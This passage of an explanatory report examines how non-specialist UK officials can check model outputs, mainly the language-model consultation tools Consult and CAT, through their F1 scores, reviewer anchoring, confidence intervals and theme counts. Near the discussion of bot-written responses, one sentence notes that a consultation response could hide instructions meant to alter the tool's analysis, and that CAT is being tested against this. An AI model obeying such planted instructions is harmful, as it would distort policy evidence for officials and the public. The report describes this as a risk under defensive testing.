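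Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the flat was. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected it. In the other, participants who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer had a clear effect. Distraction may not be the only cause, since the experiment with prior estimates also gave people their own figure to rely on. For an official working through a list of districts, a note that one district is unusual may still be more useful than the formula.

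The formula did help the researchers, who could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and so knew which flats would expose the problem. But they were looking for a fault, while the participants were trying to get through a list of flats. The situation of an official with forty districts to review is closer to that of the participants.

### Reading the evidence

People may find documents easier to check than a formula. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

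Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. The tasks differed, but putting the evidence on the same page probably helped.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent, but they still accepted over a third of the bad ones even though the evidence was one click away. Warren and colleagues say that access to the evidence helped people evaluate the AI. The experiment cannot establish this because everyone had access, so there was no comparison group.

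It did compare participants who saw a written explanation that referred to the documents with others who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty. Among those without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People can therefore rely on an explanation instead of reading the evidence. This did no clear harm here, since the groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, but the documents in a government file might be much longer and easier to quote selectively.

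The researchers had removed the sources' names. Participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language, and some found it more credible if it contained statistics. An official who opens a record with no author or date might make the same mistake.

### Checking only the unwelcome figures

In the study by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29). Checking a tool one distrusts is sensible, but the distrust may come from disliking the answer. The police officers in the Dutch experiment trusted recommendations less when these contradicted their experience. At the 2050 workshops, participants could look at example pathways from public bodies, and found a body's choices credible when they shared its values. One participant thought the discussion had made people more determined to stick with the kind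 of energy they already favoured. These findings make it plausible that officials open only the figures they dislike, though none of them shows this directly.

Checking only the disappointing forecasts can make an aggregate worse even if every correction is right. Suppose a department adds up 100 forecasts of savings. Ten are £1 million too low and ten are £1 million too high, so the errors cancel out and the total is correct. An official investigates the disappointing forecasts, finds the ten that are too low and corrects them. She has halved the number of errors, but the total is now £10 million too high. To avoid this, she could decide which forecasts to check before she sees the results, or pick them at random.

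### Who does the checking

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that publishing a model achieves little without a critical audience, people able and willing to find fault with it. Their main example is the 2050 Calculator. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people were less inclined to contest the results because the model was open.

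This rests on the developers' impressions. People may also have objected less because outside experts had already reviewed the assumptions. A member of the DECC team saw the same reaction as a benefit, telling Civil Service Quarterly that openness had lowered the risk of a hostile press. Both may be right, since openness can shield a model from suspicion and criticism whether or not they are deserved.

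Formal reviewers can miss the same problems as a model's developers. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, and was well placed to do so because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question whether that type of model was suitable. A review can also go out of date when the developers change the model.

A critical audience can be small. One person with a website found weaknesses in the 2050 Calculator and published a revised version. Most officials will never open a model's spreadsheet, and they do not need to if somebody competent has checked it recently and they can read the findings. Having several checkers with different aims, as National Grid and Friends of the Earth probably have, is better still because they will look for different faults.

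Outsiders cannot examine benefit claims or child-protection files, so the people who scrutinise the tools that use them have to work inside government. Based on the spot-check figures, caseworkers seem better suited to this than policy officials. If 5% of the records are wrong, a caseworker who recognises every error needs to read 59 records, while a policy official who recognises one in five needs to read 299. Giving the sample to the caseworker would save the department about 12 hours.

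## When the aggregate is written by a language model

Checking records takes longer when they are prose. A UK department that consults the public may receive more than 100,000 submissions. Traditionally, analysts read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then read the rest and record which themes each person raised. This produces a table of themes with a count for each.

Two UK tools now use language models for most of this work. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult, part of the Humphrey toolkit. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). The tools' accuracy is hard to establish because two careful people often disagree about which themes a paragraph contains.

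### From written answers to a dashboard

Both tools begin by generating themes. According to Consult's transparency record, which DSIT published in May 2025, the software adds background to each consultation question and sorts the responses by whether they agree with the proposal. A language model then lists the themes in each batch, and the software merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

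CAT works in much the same way, according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). It goes through the responses several times in different orders, because a passage's position in a long text can affect how well a language model handles it. It also looks for "golden insights", points that few people make but could matter to the policy.

Officials then approve the themes. With Consult, they see the proposed list, a longer list from before the final merging, and some example responses. They can add, remove, merge, split or reword themes. CAT's users also read a random sample of responses and write a comment justifying each theme they keep.

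The next step, theme mapping, assigns each response to one or more themes from the approved list. CAT runs several models and attaches a theme only if most of them agree. Consult then displays the counts on a dashboard, where an official can open a theme and read the responses behind it.

As with other kinds of drill-down, she can spot a response that does not belong under the theme, but not one that is missing from it. To find missing responses, she would have to read the ones under other themes.

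### What an F1 score measures

Evaluators of both tools use the F1 score, which compares the themes a tool assigns to a response with those a person assigns. The score combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose, and recall, the share of the person's themes that the tool found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the evaluators' example, Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes match the reviewer's, so precision is 1. Consult found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is two-thirds, and F1 is 0.8. Evaluators calculate F1 for every response and take the average.

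If Consult had chosen A, B and C and the reviewer only A and B, F1 would also be 0.8. The score therefore does not show whether a tool tends to miss themes or to add them. It also gives every theme equal weight, so missing "this plan is illegal" lowers the score no more than missing "this plan is confusing".

F1 is still more informative than the share of decisions on which the tool and the person agree, because most themes are absent from most responses and agreement on absent themes raises that share. If a reviewer picks two themes from a list of 20 for a response and the tool picks none, they agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, but F1 is zero. CAT's F1 of 0.75 in one test is therefore a better guide to its performance than its 93% agreement with people in the same test.

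### The benefits consultation

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions consulted on reforming health and disability benefits. To help the department decide whether to use Consult for the full analysis, 125 people reviewed the themes the tool had assigned to 87,738 responses. Each answer to one of the 17 questions counted as a response. The reviewers saw the text next to a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed any ticks they disagreed with.

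The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports an average F1 of 0.816 for the 70,738 responses that had one reviewer each. Reviewers changed nothing in 73% of these. Another 17,000 responses had two reviewers, who worked independently. They gave identical themes to 65% of those responses, and comparing their themes gave an F1 of 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

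That comparison favours the tool, because every reviewer started from Consult's ticks. Suppose each reviewer changes 27% of responses, chosen independently. Each then matches Consult on the other 73%, but two reviewers both keep its ticks on only 53% (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make identical changes, they will match Consult more than they match each other, even if its ticks were poor. The actual figure was 65%, not 53%, so the reviewers probably did tend to change the same responses. Policy experts also gave more feedback on the themes between the two rounds, which may have made the second round easier.

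Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so in their view Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. Missed themes are hard to see on the dashboard.

The median review took 19 seconds. Reviewers spent longer on longer responses and generally changed more in them, so they were not simply clicking through. But 19 seconds is not long to read a paragraph and compare it with a list of themes, and a reviewer could easily overlook a theme that Consult had not ticked.

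Mistakes in single responses matter less if the overall results change little. Among the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to a question, the reviewers' changes moved themes by an average of half a place in the ranking, and no theme moved by more than three places. Consult also performed about equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people, with F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815.

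An annex reports more mixed results from a test in which Consult mapped responses from a campaign website's survey to themes. In the first round, its F1 was about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against another, and the reviewers did little better against each other, at 0.48. In a second round, with one reviewer for each response, Consult's F1 rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the two rounds together "sufficiently encouraging", but such a large increase needs an explanation. It could have come from better themes or more lenient reviewers.

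### Cosmetic procedures and water

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a smaller Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers, who could again see Consult's themes, left them unchanged for 60% of responses. F1 was 0.76, and the median review took 23 seconds.

Makinson and colleagues call the rankings of themes "near-identical" before and after review. For the question they use as an illustration, the counts for the three most common themes were:

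| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

The same three themes stay at the top, but the first two change places. An official who relied on Consult would have told the minister that A was the most common theme, when the reviewers' count put B clearly ahead. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places, although some of these themes may have been so rare that a few changes could alter their rank.

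Theme A accounted for more than half of the removals on that question, and theme B for about a third of the additions. Errors like these do not cancel out as the number of responses grows. But they may be easy to fix, because an unclear description of one theme could cause most of them, and a reviewer might notice the pattern after a few dozen responses.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult on its call for evidence. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says the tool sorted more than 50,000 submissions in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Checking every submission in that time would allow less than two seconds for each, so the experts must have checked a sample. Consult's F1 score was 0.79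 against one group of experts and 0.82 against another, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

The government's announcement leads with a different comparison, in which Consult agreed with at least one of the groups almost 83% of the time and the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to match. A tool that independently matched each group on 60% of responses would match at least one of them on 84%. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, although they also favour the tool if the experts started from Consult's themes, as the reviewers in the other two evaluations did.

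### How much of the agreement is anchoring?

Anchoring occurs when seeing a first answer shifts a person's judgement towards it. For example, a reviewer may leave a doubtful tick in place even though she would not have ticked the box herself. A blind evaluation avoids this because the people who produce the reference answers have not seen the tool's answers.

The Department for Transport ran both kinds of test on CAT, with very different results:

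| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Reference answers | Mostly from paid online workers | Researchers' corrections to CAT's answers |
| Original source of the themes | People | CAT |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring cannot explain the whole gap of 0.18, because the tests differed in other ways. Online workers labelled 93% of the responses in the blind test, and they may have been less careful than professionals. On the three questions that the department's own researchers labelled, CAT's average F1 was 0.82, which reduces the gap to 0.11. However, these questions include only 600 responses, and their scores range from 0.71 to 0.90.

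Anchoring could plausibly explain some of the remaining 0.11. But in the live pilots CAT was also mapping responses to themes it had mostly written itself, which is probably easier than mapping them to someone else's. The consultations were also different, and most of the live responses came from one for which the department had upgraded the models. So anchoring probably explains less than the full 0.11, and the published results are not enough to tell how much less.

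The change in precision looks like anchoring. In the blind test, people had not chosen nearly three in ten of the themes that CAT assigned. In the live pilots, reviewers removed only about one in 25. Part of this difference arises because the department counted a theme in the blind test only if at least two of three online workers had chosen it. When the department's own researchers did the labelling, precision was 0.82, still well below the 0.96 in the live pilots.

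How CAT compares with people also depends on who the people are. On all eight questions labelled by online workers, who had not seen CAT's answers, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that CAT matches the standard of online workers. On the one question where two researchers worked independently, they agreed with each other more than CAT agreed with the researchers' labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.77 for the researchers and 0.60 for CAT. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine, CAT scored higher than the researchers, with 0.92 against 0.75, but its score came from comparing its answers with a corrected version of those same answers. Each of these two comparisons with researchers used only 50 responses.

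Consult also did slightly worse than experienced staff in an early test. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently from scratch, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. DSIT reports that the advisers matched her themes exactly 70% to 73% of the time and Consult 62%. The Scottish reviewers, who could see Consult's answers, left 60% unchanged. If seeing those answers had overwhelmingly swayed the reviewers, they should have left many more unchanged, unless the Scottish consultation was much harder to label.

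To measure anchoring properly, a department could randomly split reviewers into two groups, give both the same responses and themes, and show only one group the tool's labels. None of these evaluations did this. A simpler safeguard is to have reviewers label a few responses before they see the tool's labels.

The same problem affects the results for theme generation. In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, a recall of 75%. Recall in the live pilots was 90%, but it fell below 100% only when reviewers added a completely new theme, so a reviewer who accepted CAT's whole list would have given it a perfect score. Reviewers added nothing on 12 of the 32 questions. One consultation, on a national transport strategy, was in both tests. Its recall was about 75% on three questions in the blind test and 84% on 19 questions in the live pilot, which suggests that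 differences between consultations explain part of the gap here too.

People working alone would not necessarily do better. The two policy advisers in the early test agreed on the exact themes only 62% of the time, and they made procedural slips, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases. When a consultation is very large, departments sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses, whereas both tools process all of them.

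### What CAT's confidence intervals leave out

CAT displays a 95% confidence interval around each theme's share of the responses. To calculate it, the software draws 1,000 random samples from the responses it has labelled, allowing repeats, and works out the theme's share in each sample. It then reports the range containing the middle 95% of these shares.

The interval shows how much the share might change if a different but comparable set of people had replied. It does not allow for the possibility that CAT put responses under the wrong themes. In large consultations this second source of error can be much bigger. Suppose CAT finds a theme in 20% of 25,600 responses, the average number for each question in a consultation on driving test bookings. The confidence interval runs from about 19.5% to 20.5%. But if CAT's precision and recall for that theme were the same as its averages in the blind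 test, the true share would be about 15.8%:

20% × 0.71 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 15.8%

Even with the averages from the live pilots, it would be 20.6%, just outside the interval. A generalist who sees a range only one point wide could easily believe the figure is accurate to within half a point.

The Department for Transport hoped to show a level of certainty for each label, using the probabilities the models assign to their own output. This did not work, because the probabilities indicated almost complete certainty about every label, including those that reviewers rejected. The department also tells CAT's users about its evaluation results, and in its guidance on consultations it prefers phrases such as "a dominant view" to exact percentages. Some users did not know whether they had to publish the intervals.

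The department advises that formally checking the theme mapping should be optional. It argues that the mapping results were strong, that people also make mistakes, and that staff time is better spent approving the themes and reading responses for the final report. That is a reasonable general priority, but CAT's F1 in the blind test ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, and nobody can tell in advance which questions will score poorly. At the speed of Consult's reviewers, checking 100 responses to a question would take about half an hour, which is little time for a consultation that may influence a national policy.

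### What theme counts cannot show

Even perfect mapping would not show what the public thinks, because people choose whether to reply. One question in the benefits consultation asked how to support people who would lose Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The most common theme in the replies was that the government should keep the existing rules for the benefit. The count shows a strong objection among those who replied, and it is particularly informative because the question had not asked whether to keep the rules. But people who stood to lose money had the most reason to reply, so the count does not show how many voters shared the objection.

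The percentages in the published table for that question also do not match the stated number of responses. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) reports 12,526 responses to the question and states that 5,917 of them, or 51.6%, raised this theme. But 5,917 is only 47.2% of 12,526. The percentages for the ten named themes fit a total of about 11,470, perhaps because the department excluded some responses. An official can find this discrepancy with a calculator and no knowledge of benefits, and whether she may write "over half" depends on which total is used.

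Another question in the same document was who should face lighter job-search requirements. The most common theme appeared in 17.3% of responses, but 46.8% were grouped under "Other", which combines less common themes with responses that did not really answer the question. A briefing that listed only the top few themes would leave out much of what people wrote.

A percentage can also apply to a smaller group than readers expect. The Independent Water Commission (2025) asked people to choose their top priority for the water system and to explain if they chose "other". Nationalisation was the most common theme in these explanations, at 19% of 361 people. That is about 69 of the 1,616 people who answered the question.

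Organised campaigns affect the counts even more. Of the 50,114 submissions to the commission, 48,345 came through four campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage. In the benefits consultation, one campaigning platform asked its members its own questions and supplied 32,788 of the 47,983 submissions. These submissions express real people's opinions, but their number depends partly on how many people are on a campaign's mailing list. The commission added campaign responses to its main results where the questions matched, noted where this had increased the totals, and reported the rest separately.

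Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*, reports that the Department of Health and Social Care excluded 77% of the almost 120,000 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping because it judged that bots had produced them. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a newspaper report that almost all of the bots' responses targeted multiple-choice questions, so they would have done little to distort a count of themes in written answers. Future bots may distort these counts more, because a language model can now write thousands of different paragraphs as easily as older software could tick boxes. A malicious response could also contain hidden instructions meant to change the tool's analysis. The Department for Transport is testing CAT against this.

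Counting also works badly for important points that few people make. If 5,000 people comment on a flood wall and one engineer explains that it would divert the water into a hospital, her response should carry more weight than a theme with 2,000 supporters. CAT's golden insights are meant to catch such points. In the live pilots, CAT identified 90% of the golden insights on the final lists, but reviewers had built those lists from CAT's suggestions and a sample of responses. If three people in 5,000 make a point, a random sample of 120 has about a 7% chance of including any of them, so reviewers would rarely have noticed a rare point that CAT had missed. The blind test did not score rare points separately.

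The Independent Water Commission dealt with this by having its policy experts read each long submission from water companies, regulators and other organisations. This uses sector expertise where it is most likely to help, although an expert point from an unknown member of the public could still be lost when responses are grouped into themes.

### What specialists contribute when they approve the themes

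The choice of themes affects the result just as the choice of indicators affects an index. Suppose 18% of responses ask for more accessible transport, and no other theme exceeds 12%. Accessibility ranks first if it is a single theme. If officials split the same responses into buses (7%), trains (6%) and taxis (5%), accessibility may drop out of the top five. Some of CAT's users struggled to choose between a general theme and separate ones for each type of transport.

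Someone who knows the policy can say which distinctions the decision depends on. In the Scottish consultation, officials split a theme about "protected characteristics", such as age and disability, into one theme for each characteristic. The language model had grouped the responses sensibly, but the officials needed to know which groups of people the comments concerned. They also asked to see ten example responses for each theme instead of three, because three were not enough to judge whether a theme was sound.

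CAT's users needed an average of 160 minutes to review the themes for every 100 responses they read. Makinson and colleagues report that this work was tiring and did not get easier with practice, and that officials felt the themes had to be perfect because they could not change them later.

Specialists can also make the list worse by shortening it. When the Scottish reviewers later checked the mapping, they added the label "Other" to 14% of responses, often because no theme covered a reason they had found. Most of these reasons had been on Consult's original long list. The officials concluded that they should have trusted the tool's themes more and changed them less. Only a handful of people took part, and they were judging with hindsight, but keeping a longer list seems sensible because merging themes later is easier than restoring them.

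Consult often missed these gaps. It used "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", which means Consult had labelled a response as giving no reason when it gave one. In the benefits consultation, where reviewers had a similar option, they used it for 4.5% of responses. A theme that is missing when officials approve the list will probably stay missing unless a person reads the responses, so specialists are likely to be more useful when the list is being approved than in checking labels afterwards.

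### Use by late 2026

By the time of its 2025 evaluation, CAT had analysed about 200,000 responses from four consultations and similar exercises. In another consultation, on the railways, officials used CAT only to compare its themes with those they had already found by hand. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

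Consult has spread more slowly than its publicity suggested. The government hoped it would eventually save 75,000 days of work a year. But in September 2026 the Incubator for AI told civil servants, in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, that it could not take on new consultations. It was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider roll-out in 2027.

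An F1 score from 2025 is weak evidence about the version that an official will use in 2027, because the models will have changed. Consult's record from May 2025 lists GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer mapping mistakes, but the Department for Transport found that small changes in the instructions altered CAT's results, and that it had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever it upgraded the model.

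## How to say how sure the tool is

CAT's confidence intervals covered one kind of uncertainty but not another. An official may need to know an output's range of likely values, the quality of the evidence behind it, and whether the tool suits the question.

Suppose a model forecasts that a flood wall will prevent £30 million of damage. The range might be £18 million to £45 million because nobody knows how much it will rain. If the model's repair costs come from one flood in another town, the evidence is poor and the range may be wrong. If the model covers only river flooding and the town floods because its drains block, the model does not suit the question, but it will still produce a figure, possibly with a very narrow range.

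These problems need different responses. When the spread comes from the weather, an official can only decide how much risk to accept. When the evidence is poor, she can pay for a local survey to improve it. When the model leaves out drains, she should put the forecast aside, however much river data it contains. She could not tell which problem she had from a label such as "confidence: 80%".

### Ranges and written caveats

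Analysts sometimes leave uncertainty out because they fear that readers will stop trusting their figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this happens. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a note that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

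Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could be due to chance. The table pools the four online experiments and shows each difference from the estimate alone, divided by the typical spread of people's answers.

| Readers' reaction | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
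| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Adding a range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely reduced trust in the people who published it. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who saw only 3.9%.

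The comparison is a little unfair to written caveats, because a sentence saying only that a figure could be higher or lower gives less information than a range. Readers of that sentence may reasonably imagine a large error. Trusting an uncertain number less can also be the right reaction, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The experiments covered facts about the past and present, and people may treat forecasts differently.

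Readers noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. When the researchers halved or doubled the width, readers found the number about equally uncertain. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect on its own, so an official who reads "an estimated £30 million" will probably just remember £30 million.

### Probability words

In 1951 American intelligence officials described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. He later found that the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%. He told the story in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, an early argument for giving such words fixed meanings.

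Several organisations now do this. The table compares the scale in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, published in March 2025, with the main terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The UK figures are approximate.

| UK intelligence | Chance | IPCC | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
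| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

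An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in a UK intelligence briefing but below the threshold for "likely" in a climate report. A specialist who works with one scale every day will know what its words mean. A generalist may read both kinds of document and has no particular reason to suspect that the word means something different in each.

Readers who have not seen a probability scale will decide for themselves what percentage a phrase means. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by Kucharski, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put a percentage on various phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which has one of the narrowest bands on the UK scale. The participants were volunteers and saw the phrases without context, so trained analysts would probably agree more, but ministers and their private offices may not.

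One remedy is to choose words that people already understand in roughly the intended way. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) describes scales built from readers' own interpretations, which people understood better than the official scales.

A simpler remedy is to print the numbers next to the words. In an experiment with the American intelligence scale, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the text gave the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", compared with 32% without any guidance. Putting the numbers in a pop-up or behind a link, as a dashboard might, did not help much.

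Analysts must also be willing to use an official scale. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of American assessments complained in The Cipher Brief that the official scale was cumbersome and that only a tiny percentage of those assessments had used it.

UK intelligence analysts rate the quality of their evidence separately, as high, moderate or low confidence. They might judge an attack "likely" with low confidence, meaning that it is more probable than not but the sources are thin. This separation is sensible but hard to maintain. National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, points out that the same factors affect both judgements, so readers and analysts confuse them. A rating with a short reason would probably help more than the rating alone, because "low confidence, because we have one source" is hard to mistake for a probability.

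### How policymakers treat confidence intervals

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each person estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and estimated again.

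The researchers compared the changes with a standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence:

Weight on new evidence = V(old belief) ÷ (V(old belief) + V(new evidence))

V is the variance, which is larger when the belief or the evidence is less certain. For example, an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and then reads a study that found a rise of 6. If the study's standard error is 1, she should give it a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, and revise her estimate to 5.2. If the standard error is 4, she should give it a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 20%, and revise her estimate to 2.8.

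The participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies, a typical participant would be 95% sure that the effect lay within a band 2.2 points wide, whereas the rule would give 3.2 points. This evidence is tentative, because the effect of interval width was statistically significant in only one of three analyses and many answers fitted the rule badly, with people moving their estimates away from the new evidence or beyond it. The policymakers also started out more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

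People did respond to wide intervals in a separate task with real money. They divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. When the cash-transfer results had wide intervals, participants gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

Sample sizes may convey precision better than confidence intervals. In an online test, members of the public could spend up to 100 tokens on a study's results. Somebody following the rule would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise study and 5 for the least precise. Participants offered 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval describing the same result.

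An analyst could write "from a survey of 2,000 homes" beside a range. This would not work for a simulation, which has no sample size in the ordinary sense. A large survey can also still be biased.

Drawing the interval may not solve the problem. Vivalt and Coville described the study results in words and also showed them as bar charts, because policymakers often see results in that form. For a forecast over several years, analysts can use a fan chart, in which a line widens into shaded bands to show at a glance that the later years are less certain. But readers need to know what share of outcomes the bands contain, or they may mistake the edge of the shading for a limit on possible outcomes. A policy official who copies one number into a briefing may also leave out the chart.

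### What readers infer from fluent wording

Language models usually write a confident paragraph without giving a range, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. Yet the model calculates probabilities as it produces an answer, and these can be quite informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of 301 participants, who read answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

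If you picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the model's own probability would be higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates would be higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at different lengths. Readers responded strongly to the wording, so they can understand a caveat. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An official might trust a two-page summary more than a two-line one even if both contained the same mistake.

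Matching the wording to the model's probability seemed to make participants' estimates more accurate, although Steyvers and colleagues inferred this from cases in which the two happened to match rather than testing it directly. Participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's original answers. A generalist official is in much the same position, so a warning will help her most if she can ask a specialist.

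The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now out of date. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may still find longer answers more convincing. The method also needs meaningful probabilities, which CAT's models did not provide. In 2025 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, still considered it unclear how analysts use this kind of information and whether it changes how much they rely on a tool.

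### What senior officials asked for

The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of how analysts should present AI-supported intelligence to senior decision-makers. The resulting report from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented output from a machine-learning classifier.

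The senior officials scrutinised the AI's output much more than they usually would other intelligence. They all wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause, so they would have used the output to start an investigation but not, on its own, to justify high-stakes action.

Participants disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed in the past. This technically minded group led the conversation, and others were left out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

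Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which everyone gets a plain-language conclusion and can ask for the technical detail. They also want standard terms for AI's limitations, and guidance on when to mention AI at all, since its part in an assessment may be trivial. Analysts would get training based on a review of their needs. Decision-makers would get a basic briefing on AI and could have a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes meeting.

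Their last recommendation is a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems, with each organisation checking whether a system suits a particular problem. This is the only one of the six recommendations that directly addresses suitability, which neither a range nor a probability word can express.

The study also describes how analysts could reduce error rates and similar measures to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency, and then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence their choice of probability words and confidence statement. A single rating is convenient for a busy minister, but it is another aggregate, so an accurate but erratic model could receive the same rating as a mediocre but steady one. A reader would have to ask for the technical layer to tell them apart.

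The exercise is good evidence of what some senior officials want, but it did not compare formats or measure the quality of decisions. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they were being watched, and expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. Briefings would then be shorter, but familiarity is a poor reason to check less unless the tools have also become more reliable.

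### One flood forecast in four versions

Suppose the flood wall costs £20 million, and a department has to describe the forecast to an official who knows nothing about floods.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Single figure | The wall will prevent £30 million of damage. |
| Range | The wall will prevent about £30 million of damage, with an 80% chance that the figure is between £18 million and £45 million. |
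| Range and evidence quality | The same range, followed by: The evidence is moderate. The flood map is recent, but the repair costs come from one flood in another town. |
| Range and overturning condition | The same range, followed by: The forecast assumes that the wall protects 900 homes. Below 600, it would cost more than it saves. |

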